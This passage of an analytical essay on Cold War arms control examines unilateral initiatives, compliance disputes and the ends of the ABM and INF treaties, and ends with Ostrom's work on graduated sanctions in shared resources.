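The experiment was cautious. The State Department's list of June 1963 documents includes decisions, made at a meeting on 18 June, about preparing for overseas atmospheric tests and improving the test base at Johnston Island. Osgood's rules allow a state to keep its ability to respond, so the preparations did not contradict the plan. But a Soviet analyst who learned of them could reasonably have doubted the pledge.

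Washington had its own doubtful evidence. On 21 June, Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, and asked for his views on the coming mission to Moscow. The pledge did not cover underground explosions, so the event may not have been a violation. Kennedy kept the talks going while the question was open, whereas a strict tit-for-tat player who read the signal as defection would have stopped them.

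### Would it have happened anyway?

Kennedy's pledge not to resume atmospheric tests gave up less than it seemed to, because neither side had conducted one since the end of 1962. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article in the journal *Diogenes*, requires that a genuine initiative not demand reciprocity. Kennedy's pledge met that standard only in part, because it would lapse if anyone else tested. Khrushchev's response also required little sacrifice, since he had long preferred missiles to bombers. The Averch study described in the previous section had warned that a hostile state would gladly give up weapons it was about to replace.

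Ordinary negotiation explains much of the table. The United States had proposed a hotline in December 1962, and Moscow had agreed in principle in April 1963. Khrushchev had also agreed to receive the test-ban negotiators before Kennedy spoke, so the speech could announce their visit. The United States and Britain had also offered a test ban that left out underground tests in August 1962. The Soviet Union refused it then and accepted something very similar a year later.

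Excluding underground tests also removed the hardest monitoring problem. In the winter of 1962–63, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year to verify a full ban, while the United States wanted at least seven. States can detect tests in the atmosphere from outside a rival's territory, so a partial ban needed no inspectors. After the treaty, both superpowers carried out more tests underground than they had conducted in total before it.

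The Cuban crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to want calmer relations. It is the obvious explanation for the hotline, since slow messages had made the crisis more dangerous, but it explains the timing of the treaty less well. The fear it caused should have been strongest right afterward, yet the talks stalled for months.

Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the timing better. Chinese and Soviet delegations met in Moscow from 5 July to settle their ideological dispute, but the talks collapsed on 20 July, five days before the test-ban negotiators initialled their treaty. China denounced the treaty. Once Khrushchev had lost hope of peace with Beijing, he had more to gain from peace with Washington. But he had welcomed the speech and announced the halt in bomber production three weeks before the Chinese talks began, so their collapse can't have prompted his first response.

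The least encouraging evidence is the growth of the missile forces. The Soviet Union had about a hundred intercontinental missiles in 1963 and more than a thousand by 1969, while the United States raised its own force to 1,054 by 1967. GRIT failed in 1963 if it is supposed to slow an arms race, but the record is more favourable if its purpose is to make talks easier. The speech probably helped turn stalled negotiations into a treaty, and it changed the tone between the two governments, though most of the individual moves had causes of their own.

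### Steps that went unanswered

In May 1955, Soviet negotiators moved close to the Western disarmament terms, and in August the Soviet Union announced a cut of 640,000 troops. The United States nevertheless reserved its position on all its earlier proposals. Evangelista used this episode to test tit-for-tat and GRIT in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. He concluded from declassified American documents that Washington did not want an agreement at the time, so the game was not a prisoner's dilemma. In June 1955, Eisenhower had approved a finding that a halt to hydrogen-bomb tests was not in the American interest except as part of a comprehensive agreement.

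In a deadlock, a conciliatory step cannot restart cooperation, however sincere it is. The initiator also learns little about why the step failed. Soviet leaders could have attributed the American silence to mistrust that further steps would overcome, when the real obstacle was that the United States preferred to keep its options open.

American offers did no better. On 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, a plan known as Open Skies. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) treats it as a failed attempt at cooperation. Khrushchev dismissed it as spying, and the Soviet Union, as the more closed society, did have more to lose from aerial photographs.

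On 15 May 1955 the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France signed the Austrian State Treaty, one of the clearest agreements of the Cold War. It ended seventeen years of occupation by foreign troops, by Ferring's count in *The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 and the Cold War*. Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, studied it as a case in which the superpowers avoided a confrontation instead of managing one. The treaty required the Soviet Union to leave territory it had held for ten years, which was a more convincing sign of good faith than a promise. A summit in Geneva followed in July. The most likely reason the same Soviet opening worked on Austria but not on disarmament is that both sides could accept a neutral Austria, while Washington was not ready to limit its nuclear weapons.

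Thirty years later Mikhail Gorbachev tried persistence. He halted Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 and extended the halt several times, for 19 months in all. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that period, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 after an American test. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, trace the American refusal to several causes:

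- The Soviet Union seemed to have tested unusually often just before the halt, and Reagan said that it had "finished their tests".
- The United States was in the middle of building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed.
- Gorbachev told Reagan privately only a day before he told the public, which made the offer look like propaganda.
- American officials remembered 1961, when Khrushchev had suddenly resumed testing after a three-year pause.

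Osgood expected restraint under GRIT to build trust, but a halt that a state later reverses can make the next one less believable.

Gorbachev's persistence did have some effect. Bidgood and Revill cite Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman's judgement that it improved the Soviet image among the American public, US allies and a few Reagan administration officials. It also revived discussion of test limits. Experts from both sides met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two countries measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment, which opened the way to ratifying two older test treaties in 1990. But Washington had been pressing for such measurement visits since 1984 and got them after the moratorium had ended, so the moratorium was only partly responsible.

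### The withdrawals of 1991

The largest unilateral cuts of the nuclear age came when relations were already good. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but was ready to go ahead even if it did not. Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells and take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. He also stopped nuclear tests for a year. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further steps on successive days in January 1992.

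NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, estimates that perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons left service. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) reports that the American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years, and attributes most of the reduction to Bush's initiatives and the rest to the START treaty on long-range weapons. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing also prompted American legislators to propose one of their own, which became law in October 1992.

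Bush followed some of Osgood's rules by announcing his steps publicly, inviting an answer without requiring one and keeping a large nuclear force. But he began with a huge step, which Osgood had warned against. The large first step did no harm because few people in Moscow could have thought the United States was acting out of fear in September 1991. Some Soviet officials did doubt that the offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's advisers had to persuade them.

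Both governments also had reasons to make these cuts whatever the other did. A failed coup in August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* quoted an American official who called the scattered nuclear shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen". Bush's national security adviser thought one of the missiles Bush cancelled was "a terrible program". A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. A state that gains by disarming alone is not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the episode is weak evidence that unilateral steps can overcome a temptation to cheat. It is good evidence that they can move faster than treaties, since the START talks had taken most of a decade.

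The two sides gave up verification for speed. NTI notes that the pledges were not legally binding and that nobody could verify them, so it remains hard to establish whether each side kept them. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* adds that the United States implicitly kept the right to put the weapons back on its ships in a crisis.

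An earlier initiative shows how unilateral steps can go wrong. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for Moscow, and in 1971 the United States began destroying its stocks. It gave up little, since Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had slight military value. The step helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed. Signing the treaty was a generous response by Osgood's standards, but the Soviet government then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme, and Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. Osgood's rule that initiatives should be open to verification applied to the initiator's own steps, so a state that follows it still needs a way to check what its rival does in return.

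### Counting answers over decades

Single cases leave room for argument over what would have happened anyway, so some researchers have analysed large numbers of actions instead. *Three-Way Street*, by Goldstein and Freeman, studies relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China over forty years. It uses event data, for which coders read press reports and score each act by one state towards another on a scale from hostile to cooperative. Researchers can then estimate how much a state's behaviour in one period depends on its own past behaviour and on what the others have just done to it.

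Goldstein and Freeman found widespread reciprocity and argued that cooperative initiatives can draw cooperative responses. They described Gorbachev's policy as an enlarged version of GRIT. In later work with improved data, they found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all mixed reciprocity with bureaucratic routine, the tendency of a government to keep doing what it did before. Routine would explain why one small gesture so often seems to have no effect, and it supports Osgood's advice to persist. They also found that relations between two of the powers affected dealings with the third, as the Soviet quarrel with China may have affected Soviet dealings with the United States in 1963.

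The pattern also appears between states other than the superpowers. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied the same kind of analysis to 12 pairs of states and found that nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict responded to each other in kind.

This kind of reciprocity includes answering hostility with hostility, so it would also appear in a retaliation spiral. To support GRIT, the evidence must show that a rival responds to a friendly act when recent relations have been bad, but an average over decades mixes such moments with long stretches of ordinary diplomacy. Press reports also record only what the press could see, so such data would count the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention as cooperation and omit the secret laboratories.

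## Did false alarms destroy the ABM and INF treaties?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after years of Washington and Moscow accusing each other of cheating on both. The treaties are therefore obvious cases to check for the failure the theory describes, in which two rivals who both want an agreement lose it because of a mistaken suspicion of cheating.

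### What a noise explanation predicts

If noise destroyed a treaty, five things should be true:

1. The accused side was complying.
2. The evidence against it was ambiguous.
3. Each side took the other's retaliation for new cheating, as in a retaliation spiral.
4. Both sides still preferred the treaty to having none.
5. Better evidence would have saved it.

The first two are not enough on their own, because a state that wants to leave can use a doubtful sign as its excuse.

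The main alternatives to false alarms as an explanation are deliberate cheating, changed interests and domestic politics. A deliberate cheat hides its work and continues after a private warning, and the case against it usually gets stronger as evidence comes in. By contrast, the suspicion that the 1997 tremor near Novaya Zemlya was a nuclear test did not hold up as evidence came in. A state whose interests have changed will want to leave even if its rival complies. If domestic politics is the cause, withdrawal should follow a change of government more closely than a change in the evidence.

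### How the two sides handled doubtful cases in the 1970s

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) had each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and banned interference with them. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions, including "situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission also dealt with the Interim Agreement of 1972, which capped long-range missile launchers.

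Each government sent a commissioner with a staff of advisers. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. They kept their proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. The commission let the two governments compare what they had seen separately, which reduced the difficulties of private monitoring.

Most of what is known about its early cases comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), which contains a State Department report and testimony from two American commissioners.

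| Doubtful sign | Who raised it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile sites, 1973 | United States | Moscow said they were launch-control posts. Further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in 1977. |
| A Soviet air-defence radar, the SA-5's, that seemed to track ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | United States | Moscow denied any forbidden test. The activity stopped a short time later. |
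| Large shelters over American Minuteman missile silos, from 1973 | Soviet Union | Washington said they kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977 and gave them up in 1979. |
| A new ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, 1975 | United States | Moscow said it already had a test range there. The two sides then agreed which Soviet ranges counted. |
| A detail in the dismantling of an American ABM site in Montana | Soviet Union | American officials showed before-and-after photographs. |

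The silos look like a clear false alarm. Missiles in them would have violated the Interim Agreement, and the United States took about four years to conclude that there were none. A tit-for-tat player would have dug its own silos in the meantime.

The two sides could also settle a case without agreeing on what had happened. The Soviet Union never admitted improper use of the SA-5 radar. A guilty state that had been caught would have switched it off, but an innocent one might have done the same to end the argument. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* set out a rule for future cases, under which a missile that merely passed through a radar's field of view would not count as a test and any new doubts would go to the commission. The Americans likewise gave up their shelters without conceding that they had hidden anything.

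One of the cases was a real breach. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines. Before the Americans could complain, Soviet officials admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 of them. They promised to finish the work by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would start sea trials until then. They kept both promises. The pause in sea trials was a small penalty tied to the breach, and the Soviet Union accepted it, much as a contrite tit-for-tat player would.

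American analysts resolved some false alarms before they reached Geneva. In 1975 they examined signs that the Soviet Union might be blinding American satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines.

Sidney Graybeal, the first of the two commissioners, credited privacy for much of this success, because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous case without outsiders immediately concluding that the agreements were failing. He also thought that keeping Moscow unsure of how much American intelligence could see deterred cheating.

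These witnesses had reasons to present the record favourably. They had run the commission, and the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve a second treaty, SALT II. Others judged the same period harshly. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a 1978 press report, recounts that the former defense secretary Melvin Laird accused Moscow of cheating in a Reader's Digest article. The administration replied to its critics that the Soviets had used every loophole but had committed no clear-cut violation.

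### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could also guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), the Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Construction had begun about 1979, so the Americans had missed it for perhaps four years, though the Soviet foreign minister said it was "as big as an Egyptian pyramid".

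Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its own officials did not believe that this settled the matter. The journalist David Hoffman (2010) published internal Soviet papers on the dispute. In one, translated by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote in December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward.

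In public, the Soviet leaders bargained. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), which six of them signed in November 1987, proposed mothballing the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States did the same with its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. As a last resort, the Soviets would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

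The Soviet Union also handed the radar station to its Academy of Sciences, then suggested running it jointly with the Americans. According to the State Department record of that offer, a Kremlin faction strongly opposed tearing the radar down. The United States rejected every compromise. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become a matter of "face", in which the Americans insisted on an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give.

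After a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also said it might declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty. In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told the Americans that the radar would come down, and a month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that it "directly and openly violated" the treaty.

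Shevardnadze suggested that the military had misled the civilian leadership and that the truth had taken time to come out. That is hard to reconcile with Katayev's note, written almost three years earlier, though the note does not prove that the ministers knew what Katayev knew.

American officials were therefore right that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty, but many were probably wrong about the motive. They thought the Soviets were preparing for a nationwide missile defence and for fighting a nuclear war. Two former Soviet negotiators, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, later wrote that the location was chosen because of cost, an account the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon retells in his essay *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). An early-warning radar for that direction belonged in the far north-east, where the weather was brutal and there was nothing to support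 construction, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose the easier site and a cover story. A state can violate an agreement for petty reasons, and a rival that sees only the violation will tend to assume the worst.

### A treaty both sides read differently

The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales raised a different problem, because the two governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty meant. Moscow argued that the treaty forbade such radars outside national territory, and Washington answered that it was modernising radars that had stood there before 1972. Both governments could see the radars, so better satellites could not have resolved the dispute. The models in earlier sections leave out such disputes because they assume that everyone agrees on what counts as defection.

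The dispute over missile defence was similar. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to defend the country against ballistic missiles. In 1985 his administration adopted a "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty that allowed the testing of defences based on new physical principles. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, credits the US Senate, more than Soviet protests, with defeating this reading, because senators did not want presidents to reinterpret treaties without the Senate's consent. The Clinton administration confirmed the narrow reading in 1993.

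The two disputes reinforced each other. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that Krasnoyarsk had strengthened the argument that Soviet violations forced the United States to build its own defences, and that Shevardnadze's admission removed this rationale. This interaction is the closest the ABM case comes to a retaliation spiral, but the treaty stayed in force, and the two countries signed the START treaty in 1991.

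Accounts differ on how far American politics had already weakened the system for settling doubts. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the Reagan administration played down the commission during its first term and that public charges of cheating made useful talks there harder. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan said he had pursued Soviet non-compliance extensively in the commission and had raised it with Gorbachev in person. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists judged in 1984 that negotiators could resolve all the charges he examined, including the one about the radar. Resolving the radar dispute took five years and a change of leadership in Moscow.

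### Why the United States left in 2001

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia had to settle where the line ran between defences against long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty limited, and defences against shorter-range ones, which it allowed. In 1993 the Pentagon found that tests of a new system, THAAD, would break the treaty as then understood. The United States proposed to exempt any system not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors to 3 kilometres a second.

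In January 1995, with the talks deadlocked, Washington unilaterally declared THAAD compliant, and it began tests in April. Podvig observes that without the talks Russia could have lodged a formal complaint. Instead, Moscow could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior". The 1997 agreements covered the slower interceptors but left the hardest questions about faster ones open, and they never entered into force.

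By then the Republican majority in Congress wanted a national missile defence, and North Korea's test of a three-stage rocket in August 1998 strengthened the case for one. George W. Bush campaigned on building it and took office in January 2001. On 13 December he gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

Article XV of the ABM Treaty let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but required it to state what those events were. In its notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and non-state groups. It did not accuse Russia of anything, and Bush described relations with Moscow as hopeful and constructive.

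In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called Bush's decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. He also disclosed that the United States had repeatedly proposed that both countries leave the treaty together and that Russia had refused. Joseph Biden, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also criticized the decision, saying he was "at a loss to understand" the urgency, according to the Acronym Institute.

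A government's official reasons for leaving a treaty can hide its real ones, but the usual suspicion is that it will invent a violation as an excuse. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it could have cited a real violation, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but did not. It wanted a missile defence that the treaty prohibited, regardless of what Russia did. Its exit was due almost entirely to changed interests and a change of government rather than to noise.

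Russia responded slowly to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In June 2002 it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had a stronger beginning. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001, when the inspection period ended. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence. The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's equivalent of the Standing Consultative Commission, did not meet between 2003 and November 2016.

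American officials raised a suspected violation with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, without naming it or describing the evidence. The United States published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, only in late 2017.

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave a fuller explanation. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to his office's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile on a mobile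 launcher, which the treaty banned.

The American case therefore depended on showing that the two sets of tests had used the same missile. Analysts who mistook one missile for another would have raised a false alarm. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this complexity helps explain why the Obama administration did not release "smoking gun" evidence earlier.

The public knew much less than the two governments did. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) notes that the State Department's 2018 report still gave no details of the missile's capabilities. But the same report said that Washington had given Moscow information that included Russia's own internal designator for the launcher vehicle. American officials said they had also given Moscow the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved.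 Moscow therefore had some idea of what Washington had seen, unlike a player in a private-monitoring game who has no idea what its rival saw.

The case against Russia grew stronger over time. In July 2018 NATO's leaders said Russia was most plausibly in violation, because it had given no credible answer. In December, after the United States had shared more intelligence, the allies' foreign ministers concluded that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that broke the treaty. According to SpaceWar, Coats said Russia had by then deployed several battalions.

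Russia first said that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After they named it, Moscow acknowledged the 9M729 but said that its range was at most 480 kilometres. Krepon of Arms Control Wonk suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the General Staff had resented Gorbachev's concessions in 1987, wanted the missiles back and again relied on a cover story.

In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country since August, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to accuse it, and a missile built in 2025 may differ from one tested in 2014. Still, the claim fits the American account and would be hard to reconcile with a 480-kilometre limit.

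### Russia's counter-charges

Russia made three main accusations of its own:

- The Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same launcher does on ships.
- The United States used target missiles in defence tests that behaved like banned intermediate-range missiles.
- Armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift.

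The United States answered each accusation. It said that the Romanian launchers lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire Tomahawks, that the targets met the treaty's conditions for using boosters in research, and that drones were reusable aircraft that return to base.

The drone charge was the weakest, partly because Russia was developing armed drones too. The Mk 41 charge was more serious. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a land-based Mk 41 launcher. The Pentagon said the launcher differed from the system in Romania. The test makes Russia's worry about what the launcher could do look reasonable, though it does not show that the Romanian base ever broke the treaty. Satellite images cannot show what a closed launch tube contains or what software runs it.

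The INF dispute also partly fits the pattern that a noise explanation predicts. In late 2017 Congress responded to Russia's 9M729 by authorising research on a new American ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as it remained research. In February 2019 the Russian defence ministry published a satellite picture of a missile factory in Arizona and said that the United States had been preparing to produce banned missiles there since 2017. Russia presented an American response to its own missile as proof that the Americans had meant to cheat all along. It is unclear whether Russian officials believed this.

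### Inspections that came too late

On 23 January 2019, the Russian defence ministry showed journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow what it said were the launcher and canister of the 9M729 missile. The United States and several allies stayed away.

The display could not have settled the argument. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, which cannot be determined from a closed canister. Experts would have had to measure the fuel tank and study the engine. Russia could have staged the same display even if the missile violated the treaty. If the missile complied, Russia could have shown more, though, as Coe and Vaynman's work suggests, it might have refused in order to protect the design of a weapon it meant to use in war.

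The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, launchers and related equipment. Russia refused because it rejected the evidence behind the demand, and it also wanted its complaint about the Mk 41 addressed.

Both sides later proposed the mutual checks they had failed to agree on. In October 2020 Putin suggested that Russian experts visit the Mk 41 launchers and Western experts visit bases in Kaliningrad. NATO members dismissed the idea. In January 2022, as Russian troops massed around Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss ways to confirm that its bases in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

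An exchange of visits might well have ended the quarrel if it had been only about the Mk 41. But if the American account of the 9M729 was right, inspectors would only have confirmed the violation.

### China and the choice to leave

The Obama administration believed for more than three years that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, but it stayed in. On 20 October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave. By then the evidence of a violation was stronger, but there was also a new administration with a different view of Asia.

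China had never joined the INF Treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who led American forces in the Pacific, told senators that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. Trump mentioned China as well as Russia when he announced the withdrawal. John Bolton, his national security adviser, had argued for leaving since 2011, years before the charge that Russia was violating the treaty became public. The day after the treaty ended, the defense secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia fairly soon.

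Russia's commitment had weakened too. In 2007 Putin complained that the INF treaty bound only Russia and the United States while Russia's neighbours freely built the missiles it banned.

On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its participation in the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day. The United States said it would stay if Russia destroyed the missiles within the six months. Russia did not try, so there is no way to know whether the United States would have kept its promise. The treaty ended on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

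Russia then announced a moratorium under which it would not place such missiles in "any given region" until American ones arrived there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. NATO rejected the offer because, in its view, Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In December 2021 Moscow proposed a version under which neither Russia nor the United States would station the missiles within range of the other.

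Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. TASS quoted the foreign ministry as complaining that American missiles were moving towards deployment in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports that the ministry blamed NATO for refusing to match Russia's restraint. The United States had taken a new launcher to the Philippines in 2024 and announced plans to station missiles in Germany. Russia had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. By Osgood's standards the moratorium was a poor initiative, because its first step required the other side to accept a disputed fact without giving it a way to check.

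### Scoring the two treaties

The United States and Russia largely agree on why the ABM Treaty ended but disagree on why the INF Treaty did, so the table gives both accounts of the INF Treaty's end.

| Prediction | ABM Treaty, 2001 | INF Treaty, American account | INF Treaty, Russian account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused was complying | Nobody was accused at the end. Krasnoyarsk was a real breach, but it was over by then. | No | Yes |
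| The evidence was ambiguous | It played no part in the exit. | No, though much of it was secret | Yes, and Washington never proved its case |
| Retaliation looked like new cheating | Only in the 1980s, and the treaty survived | Russia's charges were a distraction | American missile work was itself a violation |
| Both sides still preferred the treaty | Russia did, the United States did not | Russia did not | The United States did not |
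| Better evidence would have saved it | No | No, because Russia was guilty | No, because Washington wanted to leave |

False alarms clearly did not destroy the ABM Treaty. They did not destroy the INF Treaty either, whichever government is right. The United States says Russia cheated deliberately, and Russia says the United States used a false charge as a pretext for leaving. On either account, one side no longer wanted to be bound. If Russia is right, the pretext may have rested on noisy evidence, but without the noise the United States would have looked for another reason to leave.

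Noise could still have destroyed the INF Treaty if Russia was complying and the United States sincerely believed it was not. American analysts would have had to confuse two missiles for at least five years, and the allies who saw their intelligence would have had to accept the mistake. Russia would have had to pass up a closer inspection that could have corrected the error, and the Ukrainian reports would have to be wrong. All this is possible, but it is likelier that Russia cheated and that the United States, worried about China, no longer thought the treaty worth the effort of saving. It is hard to say whether either cause would have been enough alone, though the Obama years suggest that the violation was not.

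### The disputes that left no trace

The ABM and INF treaties are a poor sample for judging how much harm false alarms do, because both treaties ended. Disputes that negotiators settle quietly get little notice, so people remember the ones that nobody could settle.

Suppose two governments have 20 disputes over compliance, of which 15 are false alarms and 5 are real violations. If talks settle 90% of the false alarms but only 20% of the violations, an average of 1.5 false alarms and 4 violations remain unsettled. A historian who studies only the unsettled disputes will find that 73% were real violations, although only 25% of all the disputes were.

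The numbers are invented, but the Standing Consultative Commission worked under the kind of secrecy that would produce this effect. When the State Department published a summary of the commission's early cases in 1978, Moscow objected that the work was supposed to stay private. Those cases are public mainly because the Senate, while debating SALT II in 1979, asked the administration to declassify the hearing. Without that debate, the gas-pipeline fires and the launch-control silos might still be secret, and Krasnoyarsk would be almost the only case known from the treaty's history.

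The missing cases could also count against the idea that consultation works. The SA-5 affair ended when the radar stopped tracking missiles, and the Americans never learned for certain what it had been doing. A quiet settlement may hide a successful violation as easily as a false alarm. Some rivals may also never have signed an agreement because they feared false accusations, and those cases leave no compliance record.

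## Should penalties grow with the seriousness of a suspected violation?

When the Soviet Union was late in dismantling its old missile launchers in 1976, it accepted a short pause in submarine sea trials, and the arms agreement survived. The best cartel in Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's model would never use so mild a penalty. Yet many institutions that have lasted for generations start with a warning or a small fine and reserve severe penalties for repeat offenders.

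### Small fines in fisheries, forests and irrigation

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal. Each user gains by taking more than the agreed amount, but everyone loses if all of them do, so they face a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* compared groups that had kept such a resource going for generations with groups that had failed, and listed eight features that the successful groups tended to share.

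One of the eight design principles is graduated sanctions. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, users who break the rules are likely to face penalties "depending on the seriousness and context of the offense", imposed by other users or by officials accountable to them. In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, for example, a guard could settle a minor offence by demanding some cash or sake, while the village could ostracise a persistent offender.

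Ostrom observed that users follow burdensome rules as long as they believe that most others do. When guards catch and lightly fine a first offender, the other users learn that cheats get caught. A heavy fine could make a loyal member resentful if he is a farmer who once took extra water to save his crop.

It is harder to show that the graduated penalties caused the success. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do. That supports self-government more than graduated penalties in particular. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) describes a more direct test, in which people in a laboratory shared a resource under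 either strict penalties or penalties that depended on a player's past offences. The graduated penalties worked better in the long term. But *Taking sanctioning seriously*, which uses several centuries of records from European commons, finds that members did not always rely on penalties to deal with free riders.

Governments should also be careful about copying villages, because a government that imposes sanctions usually pays part of the cost, whereas a guard who collects a bottle of sake loses nothing.

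### When motives and violations vary

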